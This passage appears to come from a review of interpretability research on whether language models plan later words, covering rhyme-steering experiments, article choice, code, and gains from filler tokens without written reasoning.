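In the animal stories, replacing the hidden state at the end of the prompt rarely changed the animal. This kind of intervention works much better on rhymes. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", the second must end in a rhyme such as "rabbit" or "habit". If a model has already chosen one of these words when it starts the second line, changing its hidden states at that point should change the ending, and perhaps the words leading up to it.

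### The rabbit couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the couplet quoted earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's feedforward networks using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at any position, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers can therefore follow how one feature activates another and turn single features up or down.

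The trace led back to the line break after "grab it", though the researchers had expected features for sound and features for meaning to combine only at the last word. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Halfway through the second line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like", and at the end of the line they promoted "rabbit" itself.

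A trace describes the transcoder's imitation of Claude, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote the line about a "powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green" from another poem, repeating this at different tokens. The final word changed only when they made the change at the line break.

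In a larger test, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem's second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green" it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In both new lines, the earlier words fit the ending. Other lines were clumsier, such as "who tried to be helpful and green".

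This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning, but it comes from few examples. Testing two words in each of 25 poems gives at most 50 lines, and with 50 lines the 95% interval around 70% is about 56% to 81%. The test at successive tokens used a single poem. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because Claude does not always plan. The 70% therefore measures how often Claude writes towards a word once its feature is active, but not how often Claude activates such a feature by itself.

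The test at successive tokens changed only features for whole words, so it does not rule out that changing the rhyme sound at "grab it" would work just as well. This possibility matters for the comparison with other models below. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the test exactly because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Jacopin also points out that the researchers did not document how strongly they changed the features.

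### Articles and verbs

A plan can be much shorter than a line of verse, as in the accountant example. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of these, 105 required "an" as the next word. They also generated 360 short subtraction stories, such as one where there are two cats and one goes away, which the model has to continue after "Now, there". The verb "is" is correct only if the answer is 1, so the model needs the number before it writes the verb.

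All five models did well when the sentence required "a" or "are", the more common forms in these tasks. The two smallest always wrote "a", even before "accountant", and mostly failed to write "is" when it was required. The 14B model was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an" and in all of those that required "is". The smaller models could do the arithmetic, since they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", but they evidently failed to use the answer when choosing the verb.

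To see whether the larger models used the upcoming noun, Hanna and Ameisen traced features with a separate transcoder for each layer. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the planned word in the output or had that word in at least half of the ten texts that activated it most.

They set these features to zero where the model had chosen correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often failed at the task. Neither change had much effect on "a", which a model can write by default. Boosting random features did not help.

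The vector for "accountant" might resemble the vector for "an", so that boosting "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks any indirect effect. Boosting then hurt about as often as it helped. The noun features must therefore work mostly through other features, such as those that promote "an", as expected under backward planning.

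*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a likely intermediate step in three other models with 1 to 3 billion weights. (Allomorphs are forms of the same word or ending, such as "a" and "an".) A single direction in these models' token embeddings separates words that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant sound. Kim and Lee fitted this direction on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It then classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly, including "hour" and "university".

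They also invented tokens that differed only along this direction, and used them as nouns in a Chinese sentence that the models translated into English. As the invented noun became more vowel-like, the models switched from "a" to "an". When the model chooses the article, its hidden state already predicts the noun, and the model uses the predicted noun's sound to choose. These models succeed where the smallest Qwen-3 models fail, perhaps because the Chinese sentence contains the noun, while the Qwen-3 models have to infer it from a description.

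Maar and colleagues found an effect on articles in all 23 models they tested, again starting at about a billion weights. They steered the models at the end of a question from one answer to another, for example from "elephant" to "whale", and the share of "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction. This measure is more lenient than Hanna and Ameisen's because any shift counts, even if the model still often chooses the wrong article. The steering may also have changed what the question seemed to be about, in which case the model could have worked out the new answer afterwards and the steering vector would not correspond to a stored plan for "whale".

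Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, much like one long word, so that writing "an" just begins that unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1". Maar and colleagues tested similar subtraction problems on Gemma3 27B, steering at the question mark. When they steered from an answer of 3 towards 1, the verb changed to "is" in 9.4% of responses and the number changed to 1 in 9.0%. Gemma never answered 1 when they wrote "is" into the prompt themselves, so the change in verb alone does not explain the change in number.

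This suggests a planned number, but the evidence is weak. For one question, the figures were 93% and 58%. Each answer had ten test questions, so nearly all of the effect on the verb may come from that one. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of responses but never changed the number to 3. It seems to have altered a representation of singular and plural without altering the answer.

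These abilities also vary from task to task. On a Spanish version, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a counted noun needs a measure word that suits it, as "bread" needs "loaf" in English. When they swapped the planned nouns' features among ten sentences, the measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. They conclude that models learn each kind of planning separately, and sooner where it is common and reduces the loss more.

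### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Couplets require the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had a 32B model write 985 first lines on topics such as friendship and the weather, and the five smaller models complete the couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

The traces in the larger models show a process very different from the one in Claude. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position direct attention to the end of the first line, where other features represent the rhyme sound, such as "-ayed". Attention copies the sound forward, and the sound stays active until the model writes a word that rhymes.

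Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by boosting the features for "near the end of a line" early in the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Turning these features down instead made the larger models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had originally completed correctly, but the lines remained fluent.

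To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 14B model then ended its line in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is moderately good given that it rhymed only 60% of the time without the intervention. They count this result as forward planning.

They then tested whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line, and let the model fill it in while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either wording. Steering did change the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it did so more than random sampling would, but the changes apparently did nothing to make the new rhyme more likely.

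In a few couplets, the 14B model did have features for a specific upcoming word. One for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features during ordinary children's stories, "She saw a cat" could become "She saw a cat in the night". But in the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the word, remained coherent and had wording that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen see this as an early form of planning for short phrases, but they say they are very uncertain.

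### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They steered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using the difference between average hidden states, as in the earlier example. They generated 1,000 couplets for each condition, using ten rhyme sounds and 20 pairs of sounds. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering.

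Their test of backward planning is the regeneration test described earlier, in which the model fills in the last word of the second line without seeing the first. Suppose the first line ends in "brick" and the model continues with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model is later given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it completes this with a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than it does for lines written for other rhymes, the wording must favor such words.

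Every model did better than this baseline. Steered lines did about as well for the new rhyme as ordinary lines did for the original. For example, when Maar and colleagues steered the brick couplet towards rhymes with "pain", the model's most likely ending became "enduring sun and rain", where "sun and" makes "rain" easy to guess.

The regeneration test could give a positive result without planning, because a rhyme word is related to the subject of the line as well as to its sound. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and so are their second lines. Such a second line would make "light" or "bright" more likely even if the model had not planned the rhyme while writing it. This is less of a problem for steered lines, because the first line keeps its original subject. But the steering vector comes from lines that end in different words, so it may contain some of their meaning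 too.

Whether the first line stays in the prompt also explains much of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen. They keep it there and leave the steering on, so the model can look back for the required rhyme whatever the second line says, and better wording can add little. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so the model has only the second line's wording to go on. Their test can therefore detect slight preparation that makes no difference when the first line is present. The two results are compatible if models prepare weakly, mostly in the last few words.

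The attention heads that Maar and colleagues identified in Gemma2 9B fit this explanation. Two heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points in the second line, usually near its end. In four couplets, the researchers copied these two heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one, which reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word.

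### Changing the rhyme word or the line break

Steering at the last word of the first line does not show that a model has stored a plan, because it would also work on a model that does no planning and attends to that word only when it has to produce a rhyme. Replacing the hidden state at "fright" with the state at "fear" would lead this model to write something like "appear" many tokens later. The intervention would work only by changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, and typing "fear" into the prompt would do the same.

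Changing the line break is a stricter test because the first line still ends in "fright". A model that relies only on that word will keep rhyming with it. If the rhyme changes, later positions must be using information that the model stored at the line break.

Ma and Rui compared these two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the hidden state in all layers at one position with the state from a prompt that had a different rhyme word. The table shows how often the model then produced the other prompt's rhyme.

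| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had a clear effect. Replacing the state in layer 33 alone redirected 63% of lines, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Around layer 30, replacing the rhyme word stops working and replacing the line break starts to work. Later positions thus seem to rely on the rhyme word in the early layers and on the line break after that.

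Probes would have suggested a different conclusion. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better from the line break than from the next position, but replacing the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Attention had apparently copied information about the rhyme to a position where the model did not use it.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, these heads attend to the rhyme word, three of them almost exclusively. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted these outputs into a new run of the original prompt, changing nothing else. This redirected 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they had replaced the whole state. Random sets of heads and the feedforward networks at the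 line break had no effect.

These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts. With 20 samples per pair, the share of redirected lines at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%. A cross-check on many more prompts showed the same pattern, with steering at the line break redirecting 85% to 95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B.

Maar and colleagues also found that the line break has a strong effect in this model. When they steered there instead of at the last word, the regeneration test gave similar results, so the words in between adapted as well. Gemma3 27B still planned well when they blocked its attention to either position alone, but did poorly when they blocked both. Both the line break and the last word therefore hold information about the rhyme.

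Size alone does not explain which models use the line break. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, Gemma2 9B used it but larger Qwen models did not. Ma and Rui found no effect in a 70B Llama model. It is unclear what the two Gemma models have in common with Claude 3.5 Haiku that the others lack.

### What a failed intervention at the line break shows

Jacopin looked for the line-break effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. He had three of them write the last line of a four-line poem and added a feature for a new word at the line break before that line. In Gemma 2 2B, the new word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the added word, "around", and still ends with the poem's rhyme.

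The choice of features may partly explain this. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a word in the output, while Lindsey and colleagues traced features backwards from a word that Claude had written. A feature that directly promotes "around" is likely to produce "around" straight away. A plan in some other form would not have appeared in his search.

He therefore also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, which requires no choice of features. The new state came from a poem that differed only in the last word before the break. In Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 lines then ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4%. The two states differed, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but that information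 did not affect the rhyme.

This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models. Jacopin reads it as limiting how far the Claude result generalizes, not as refuting it. That reading is right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably much larger than any model he tested.

His experiments also make the result for Gemma-3-27B more convincing. A change at the line break can alter the next word, which then influences the rest of the line. Ma and Rui's prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the replaced state could not change them. It must therefore have influenced the rhyme through attention later in the line.

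### A stored sound or a stored word

A causal effect at the line break may reflect a planned rhyme sound rather than a particular word. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B might copy only the sound "-ight", with "night" or "light" selected at the end of the line. Claude's features, however, represented particular words.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" at the line break. The two words rhyme, so a vector that encoded only their shared sound could not favor either one. Steering changed the probability of a word by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and up to 50 in Gemma3 27B. This is some of the best evidence that an open model plans a specific word, but the documented test used only one first line, and the vectors came from a handful of prompts. The "night" and "light" prompts may also have differed in subject.

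The evidence suggests that most of the other models store a rhyme sound. Hanna and Ameisen's rhyme features respond to vowels and final consonants, and the model combines them with the rest of the line only near the end of the line. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. The sound constrains a later word and can influence a few words before it, but the model has not yet selected an ending for the line.

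Nainani and colleagues found even less planning when they gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met their criteria for planning. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. Other features responded to sounds and to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab". These seem to have combined at the end to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

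The table compares the rhyme experiments. Those that changed the rhyme word, or the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, usually succeeded, but changing the line break worked in only a few models.

| Study | Models | Where the change was made | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Line ends in the added word | 70% of cases in 25 poems |
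| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line | New rhyme, and wording that favors it | About 40% new rhymes at 14B; little effect of wording |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word or line break | New rhyme, and regeneration without the first line | Last word works in all; line break works well in two model sizes |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word or line break | New rhyme | Line break works only in Gemma-3-27B |
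| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier position | Next word, a middle word and the goal word all change | No planning in the carrot couplet |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Line break | New rhyme, or higher probability of a new rhyme word | No clear effect |

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal because all 23 models passed their two main tests. That is fair under their definition, which requires both an early representation with a causal effect and wording that makes the goal word more likely. But passing these tests does not show that every model chooses a word at the start of the line, as Claude appears to have done with "rabbit".

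### Planning in code

Programs also contain words that depend on later ones. A programmer who wants to sort a list by its second column must start an extra argument before specifying the column. Nainani and colleagues used the same criteria as for the couplet on 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. The model seemed to plan in some cases and improvise in others, even within one program.

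In their most convincing example, the model has to write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. It begins by writing the list's name, "digits", and then sorts the list. Just before "digits", a feature in layer 17 already promotes "sort". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote "max_num =" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests. The model apparently starts with the list's name because it is about to sort the list, which makes this case similar to the accountant example.

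In another task, the model has to write a program that sorts pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the program needs the number 1 to refer to that element. A feature at the word "sorted" promotes "1" well before the model writes it. Suppressing the feature makes the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, which ends the instruction and leaves no place for a "1". But the same result would follow if the feature represented only the need for a special sorting rule, and the model chose the number later.

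The third example is doubtful. The model must compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, from the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the prompt, more than 160 tokens earlier. If the task was to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read what to compute, so its state at "find" could not contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect method, but changing an early layer can disturb the computation in many ways.

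In one task, suppressing a feature for the word "for" ruined the program, but the researchers labeled this case "can't say" because the prompt also contained "for". This label does not resolve the problem with "find".

They also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved the tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but did worse on the ones where it planned. They also found signs of planning in the base model, and suggest that instruction tuning refines this ability instead of creating it. Maar and colleagues similarly found that tuned models generally scored higher on their rhyme measures. However, programming tasks that seem to require planning may simply be harder, so the base model would do worse on them even if it planned just as well.

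## Extra computation on meaningless tokens

Researchers can also test for pre-caching using only a model's answers, without the access to hidden states that the rhyme experiments required. They insert a fixed run of tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between a question and its answer, allow no written reasoning, and check whether accuracy rises. These filler tokens are the same for every question, so they contain no information about it. Predicting the next dot takes almost no computation, and computation about the question would not improve that prediction. If computation at the dots makes the answer more accurate, it must be serving a later token. The model could similarly use the zeros that padded the multiplication problems to compute for later tokens.

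### From the question to the fillers to the answer

A prompt might ask for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, then end with ten dots and the word "Answer". At each dot, the model can attend to hidden states from the whole question. It could retrieve 74 at some dots and 6 at others, then add the two numbers at the last position. Without the dots, it would have to do all of this in the last few positions of the prompt, because earlier positions cannot attend to the complete question.

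Fillers placed before the question cannot help in this way. The causal mask prevents them from attending to the question, so their hidden states are the same whatever the question is. They are a useful control because the last position can still attend to them, and they make the prompt as long and as odd as fillers placed after the question do.

Filler tokens add positions but no layers. When a model writes out an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer at the next step, whereas a filler token such as a dot passes no result back. Fillers can therefore allow many computations in parallel, but they cannot extend a chain of dependent steps beyond what the number of layers allows.

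### Two tasks built for fillers

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed two tasks that benefit from this kind of parallel work. In 3SUM, the model reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. With filler dots, the model can use each dot to add one pair of strings in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. At the last position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

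A four-layer transformer with 34 million weights, trained on 10 million examples, solved the task for lists of six strings with or without filler tokens. On lists of twelve, accuracy was 100% with fillers and 66% without, even though the models without fillers trained for five times as many passes through the data.

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs add up to zero in the same sense. One of ten sets of shifts disguises the digits, and only the last input token identifies which set. The model can do little useful work while it reads the list, so it needs positions after the list to do the computation. The fillers were the disguised list repeated, with dots in between. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with fillers and 78.7% without, compared with 95.1% when the model wrote out the undisguised list.

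Pfau and colleagues tested whether the 3SUM model used its filler dots by freezing all but the last attention layer of a model trained on lists of 14 strings, then retraining that layer with fewer dots. The model needed about 60% of the original 184 dots, or roughly 110, to reach 98% accuracy. A list of 14 has 91 pairs, so this is roughly the number one would expect if the model uses one dot per pair.

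The model needed a great deal of help to learn this. In half of the training sequences, the written sums of all the pairs replaced the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without fillers. Training on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results also failed to help in eight of nine runs.

This complicates the case for pre-caching. In the sequences with written sums, the loss on each sum directly trains the model to compute it, and the same weights can then compute it at a dot. Only the signal from the final answer could produce pre-caching here, and that signal was not enough by itself. The trained model clearly performs computation at the dots for use at a later token, but it probably learned most of that computation through ordinary next-token prediction.

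### From null results to gains

Tests on commercial language models in 2023 had mostly found no benefit from filler tokens. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with them than when answering immediately. GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on one set of school mathematics problems but little on other tasks.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that filler tokens helped on harder problems. Adding them after competition mathematics problems raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without written reasoning from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem had a similar effect.

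Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, then tested questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Counting from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on chains of two facts and from 18% to 34% on chains of three. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two facts but only from 5% to 7% on three. Every model was at or near chance on chains of four. Since fillers cannot lengthen the chain a model can follow, they probably make each step more reliable, perhaps by letting the model attempt the same lookup at many positions.

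The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt forced it to begin its answer and marked a response wrong if it returned any reasoning. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the results.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models 1,000 problems of each of two kinds, with ten solved examples in the prompt. One kind was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and the other was multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The fillers were the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy in percent for nine of the models.

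| Model | Arithmetic, without fillers | Arithmetic, with | Multiplication, without fillers | Multiplication, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
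| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Only the Claude and Gemini models clearly gain on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gain only on multiplication, and GPT-5.5 has almost no room to improve. Changes of two or three points may be due to chance. Baherwani and colleagues describe their margins as 95% intervals, but for most models the margins match a single standard error, so the actual 95% intervals are about twice as wide.

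The largest apparent gain, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, is misleading. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of the responses with fillers, and the researchers discarded those responses, which probably left the easier problems. They could not prevent this by starting the model's answer for it, because Opus 4.6 does not support that. They could with Opus 4.5, and its accuracy with fillers then fell from 67.4% to 57.0%.

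### More computation or a different prompt

Fillers might help because the model computes at their positions, or because a long run of them, such as numbers, signals a hard question and leads the model to process the final position more carefully. Baherwani and colleagues' tests on Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" repeated as the filler, favor the first explanation. With fillers after the question, accuracy on multiplication rose from 71.8% to 80.7%. It was 80.8% when the instructions did not mention fillers, so the model was not just following a hint to use them. With the same fillers before the question, accuracy was only 73.4%, and on arithmetic it was slightly lower than without fillers. If the fillers only signaled difficulty, they should have helped about as much before the question as after it.

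It does not rule out other effects, because tokens just before the answer can influence how a model answers in ways that earlier tokens cannot. In an extreme case, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to zero when the fillers were animal names, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs.

An experiment on Qwen3-235B is stronger evidence against the simple account. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting raised its accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the fillers from attending to anything before them, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The fillers had no access to the numbers being multiplied, so this small gain must have another cause, such as a change in positions or in how the last position distributes its attention. A better answer after fillers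 is therefore not proof of pre-caching unless someone also examines the model's internals. The researchers could not repeat the test on Opus 4.5, whose internals are not public.

Repeating the problem is even harder to interpret. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models two copies of each prompt in a row, in tests from early 2025. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never got significantly worse. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help. Every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Repetition helped more, for example, when the answer options came before the question, an order in which the options in the first copy cannot attend to the question.

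A second copy of the prompt thus adds positions and lets the model reread it. It may also clarify the task. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two facts and gave it no solved examples, five repeats raised accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%, almost as high as with both repeats and ten examples. Only part of the gain from repetition can therefore count as evidence that the model computes on spare tokens.

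DeepSeek V3, one of the seven models that the periods did not help, gains substantially from dots on other tasks when the prompt includes examples with dots. The failure of the periods therefore does not show that those models could not use fillers.

### What models compute at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with intermediate values that researchers can look for in the hidden states. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with filler tokens.

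| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54 → 72 | – |
| Add two atomic numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give one letter of a city's or element's name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. Fillers placed before the question again did not help. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, which suggests that an irregular sequence disrupts the model. Fillers also helped Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, when it had to answer without written reasoning, even if it wrote the fillers itself.

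As expected, the position that produces the answer attends to the fillers, which in turn attend to the question. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, this position gives 15.8% of its attention to the question without fillers. With fillers, it gives 3–4% to the question and 13–18% to the fillers.

Brauer and colleagues examined what the fillers hold by passing hidden states from different layers directly through the model's output layer and noting which number scored highest. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved the facts and failed to add them.

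They then used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on these values. They took two questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question's run with those from the other's. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's most likely next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Complete switches may be rare because the last position can still attend to the original question.

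A finer test used pairs of atomic numbers with 50 dots and changed only the first number. Replacing just the 12 positions where that number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler positions. Replacing the other 41 had little effect. The fillers therefore hold specific values that influence the answer, which is much stronger evidence than a gain in accuracy. Blocking these models' fillers from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B, would show how much of the gain depends on those values.

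### Where the ability comes from

The values computed at the dots don't help predict the next dot, but a later position uses them. A trained model that pre-caches would show this pattern, but the definition of pre-caching also requires that the model learned the feature because of its later use. Ordinary text rarely has a hundred dots between a hard question and its answer, so training is very unlikely to have rewarded this exact behavior, and the ability must carry over from other text.

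The benefit from fillers may come from training text in which the model learned to use easy tokens to prepare for hard ones, which would be true pre-caching. It may also come from circuit sharing, since the layers that retrieve a fact at the answer position also run at every dot, with the same question in context. Brauer and colleagues found some support for circuit sharing on the equations. The intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same order of layers as they do at the answer position without fillers, as if the model spread its usual single pass over more positions. Separating the two explanations would require training a model without the signal from later losses and testing whether fillers still help it.

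Either way, filler experiments provide little evidence about planning a later word. The question determines the correct answer before the first dot, and the dots are fixed, so the answer cannot shape the wording that leads up to it, which makes backward planning impossible. The values that Brauer and colleagues traced were mostly steps towards the answer, such as 74 and 6, while the answer itself, 80, became readable only at the end. This resembles the stored sines much more than the choice of "rabbit" at the start of a line.

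## Why results from synthetic tasks may not hold for natural language

In the sine task, a two-layer network computes a sine for every number it reads, even when it will need only about one in ten of them. On web text, GPT-2's loss is only 0.12 per token higher when it is trained so that the loss on later tokens cannot influence computation at earlier ones. Both results come from Wu and colleagues, who stress that pre-caching and breadcrumbs depend on both the architecture and the dataset. Neither result can therefore be assumed to hold for other data, and there are several reasons to doubt that the sine result holds for text.

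### Features that help now and later

In the sine task, nothing that helps with the current answer helps with the later sums, but in text, most of what determines the next word also affects the words after it. A model that learns to predict the next word therefore learns most of what it needs to predict later ones. The small gap in GPT-2 fits this explanation, as does Rofin and colleagues' finding that the features of Gemma 2 2B that mostly affect the next prediction also contribute most to look-ahead.

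However, the gap can be large even when the overlap is large. Rofin and colleagues found a difference of 0.76 on children's stories, where simple sentences about the same few characters should overlap at least as much as web text does. Their stricter cut to the training signal may explain part of this difference, but probably not all. A circuit with two attention layers fails if its first step is missing, however many other features the model has. Overlap is a good reason to expect a smaller gap in text than in the sine task, but not a gap near zero.

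### How much a distant plan is worth

Training reduces the average loss over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a plan made several words earlier, and planning lowers the loss on that token by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.02, which is less than 1% of GPT-2's loss of 3.28.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is why a model may learn to plan for "a" or "an" but not for couplets. Articles affect the loss more, and a small model lacks the capacity to learn both skills. They also think backward planning is hard to learn, because the model must pick a later word and then work out what should come before it, which varies with the kind of text.

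The sine task provides the best objection to the idea that planning won't develop if it lowers the loss only slightly. When only 1% of positions have a marker, pre-caching lowers the average loss by only about 0.01, yet ordinary training still produces it. (The sine task uses a different kind of loss, so this figure is only roughly comparable with GPT-2's.) But the network has little else to learn in that task, while in GPT-2 a reduction of 0.02 competes with thousands of other possible improvements. The benefit of planning relative to the other improvements still available seems to be what matters, and it changes during training. If so, a small benefit would delay planning in text without preventing it.

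The claim that few words depend on a distant plan is also uncertain. Thankaraj and colleagues point out that people usually know their goal before they choose their words, so a goal may shape most of a text. Yan and colleagues conclude that next-token training should, in principle, teach planning over the whole sequence. They cite a proof by Blondel and colleagues that a next-token predictor is equivalent to a model that scores whole sequences.

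The probability of "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" equals the total probability of all continuations that start with "an", so a perfect predictor has to give the right weight to the words that follow. This does not show how much a real model gains by getting closer to that ideal. Yan and colleagues note that studies of models in use have mostly found short-range planning.

### What teacher forcing hides

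Suppose a model fails to foresee "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of only 0.2, for a loss of 1.61 on that token. The training text then supplies "an", so the model predicts the noun from a context that already contains the correct article. During training, it never has to continue from "is a" to a word that needs "an". Following Bachmann and Nagarajan's work on star graphs, Hanna and Ameisen suggest that supplying the correct text at each step, known as teacher forcing, reduces the pressure to plan.

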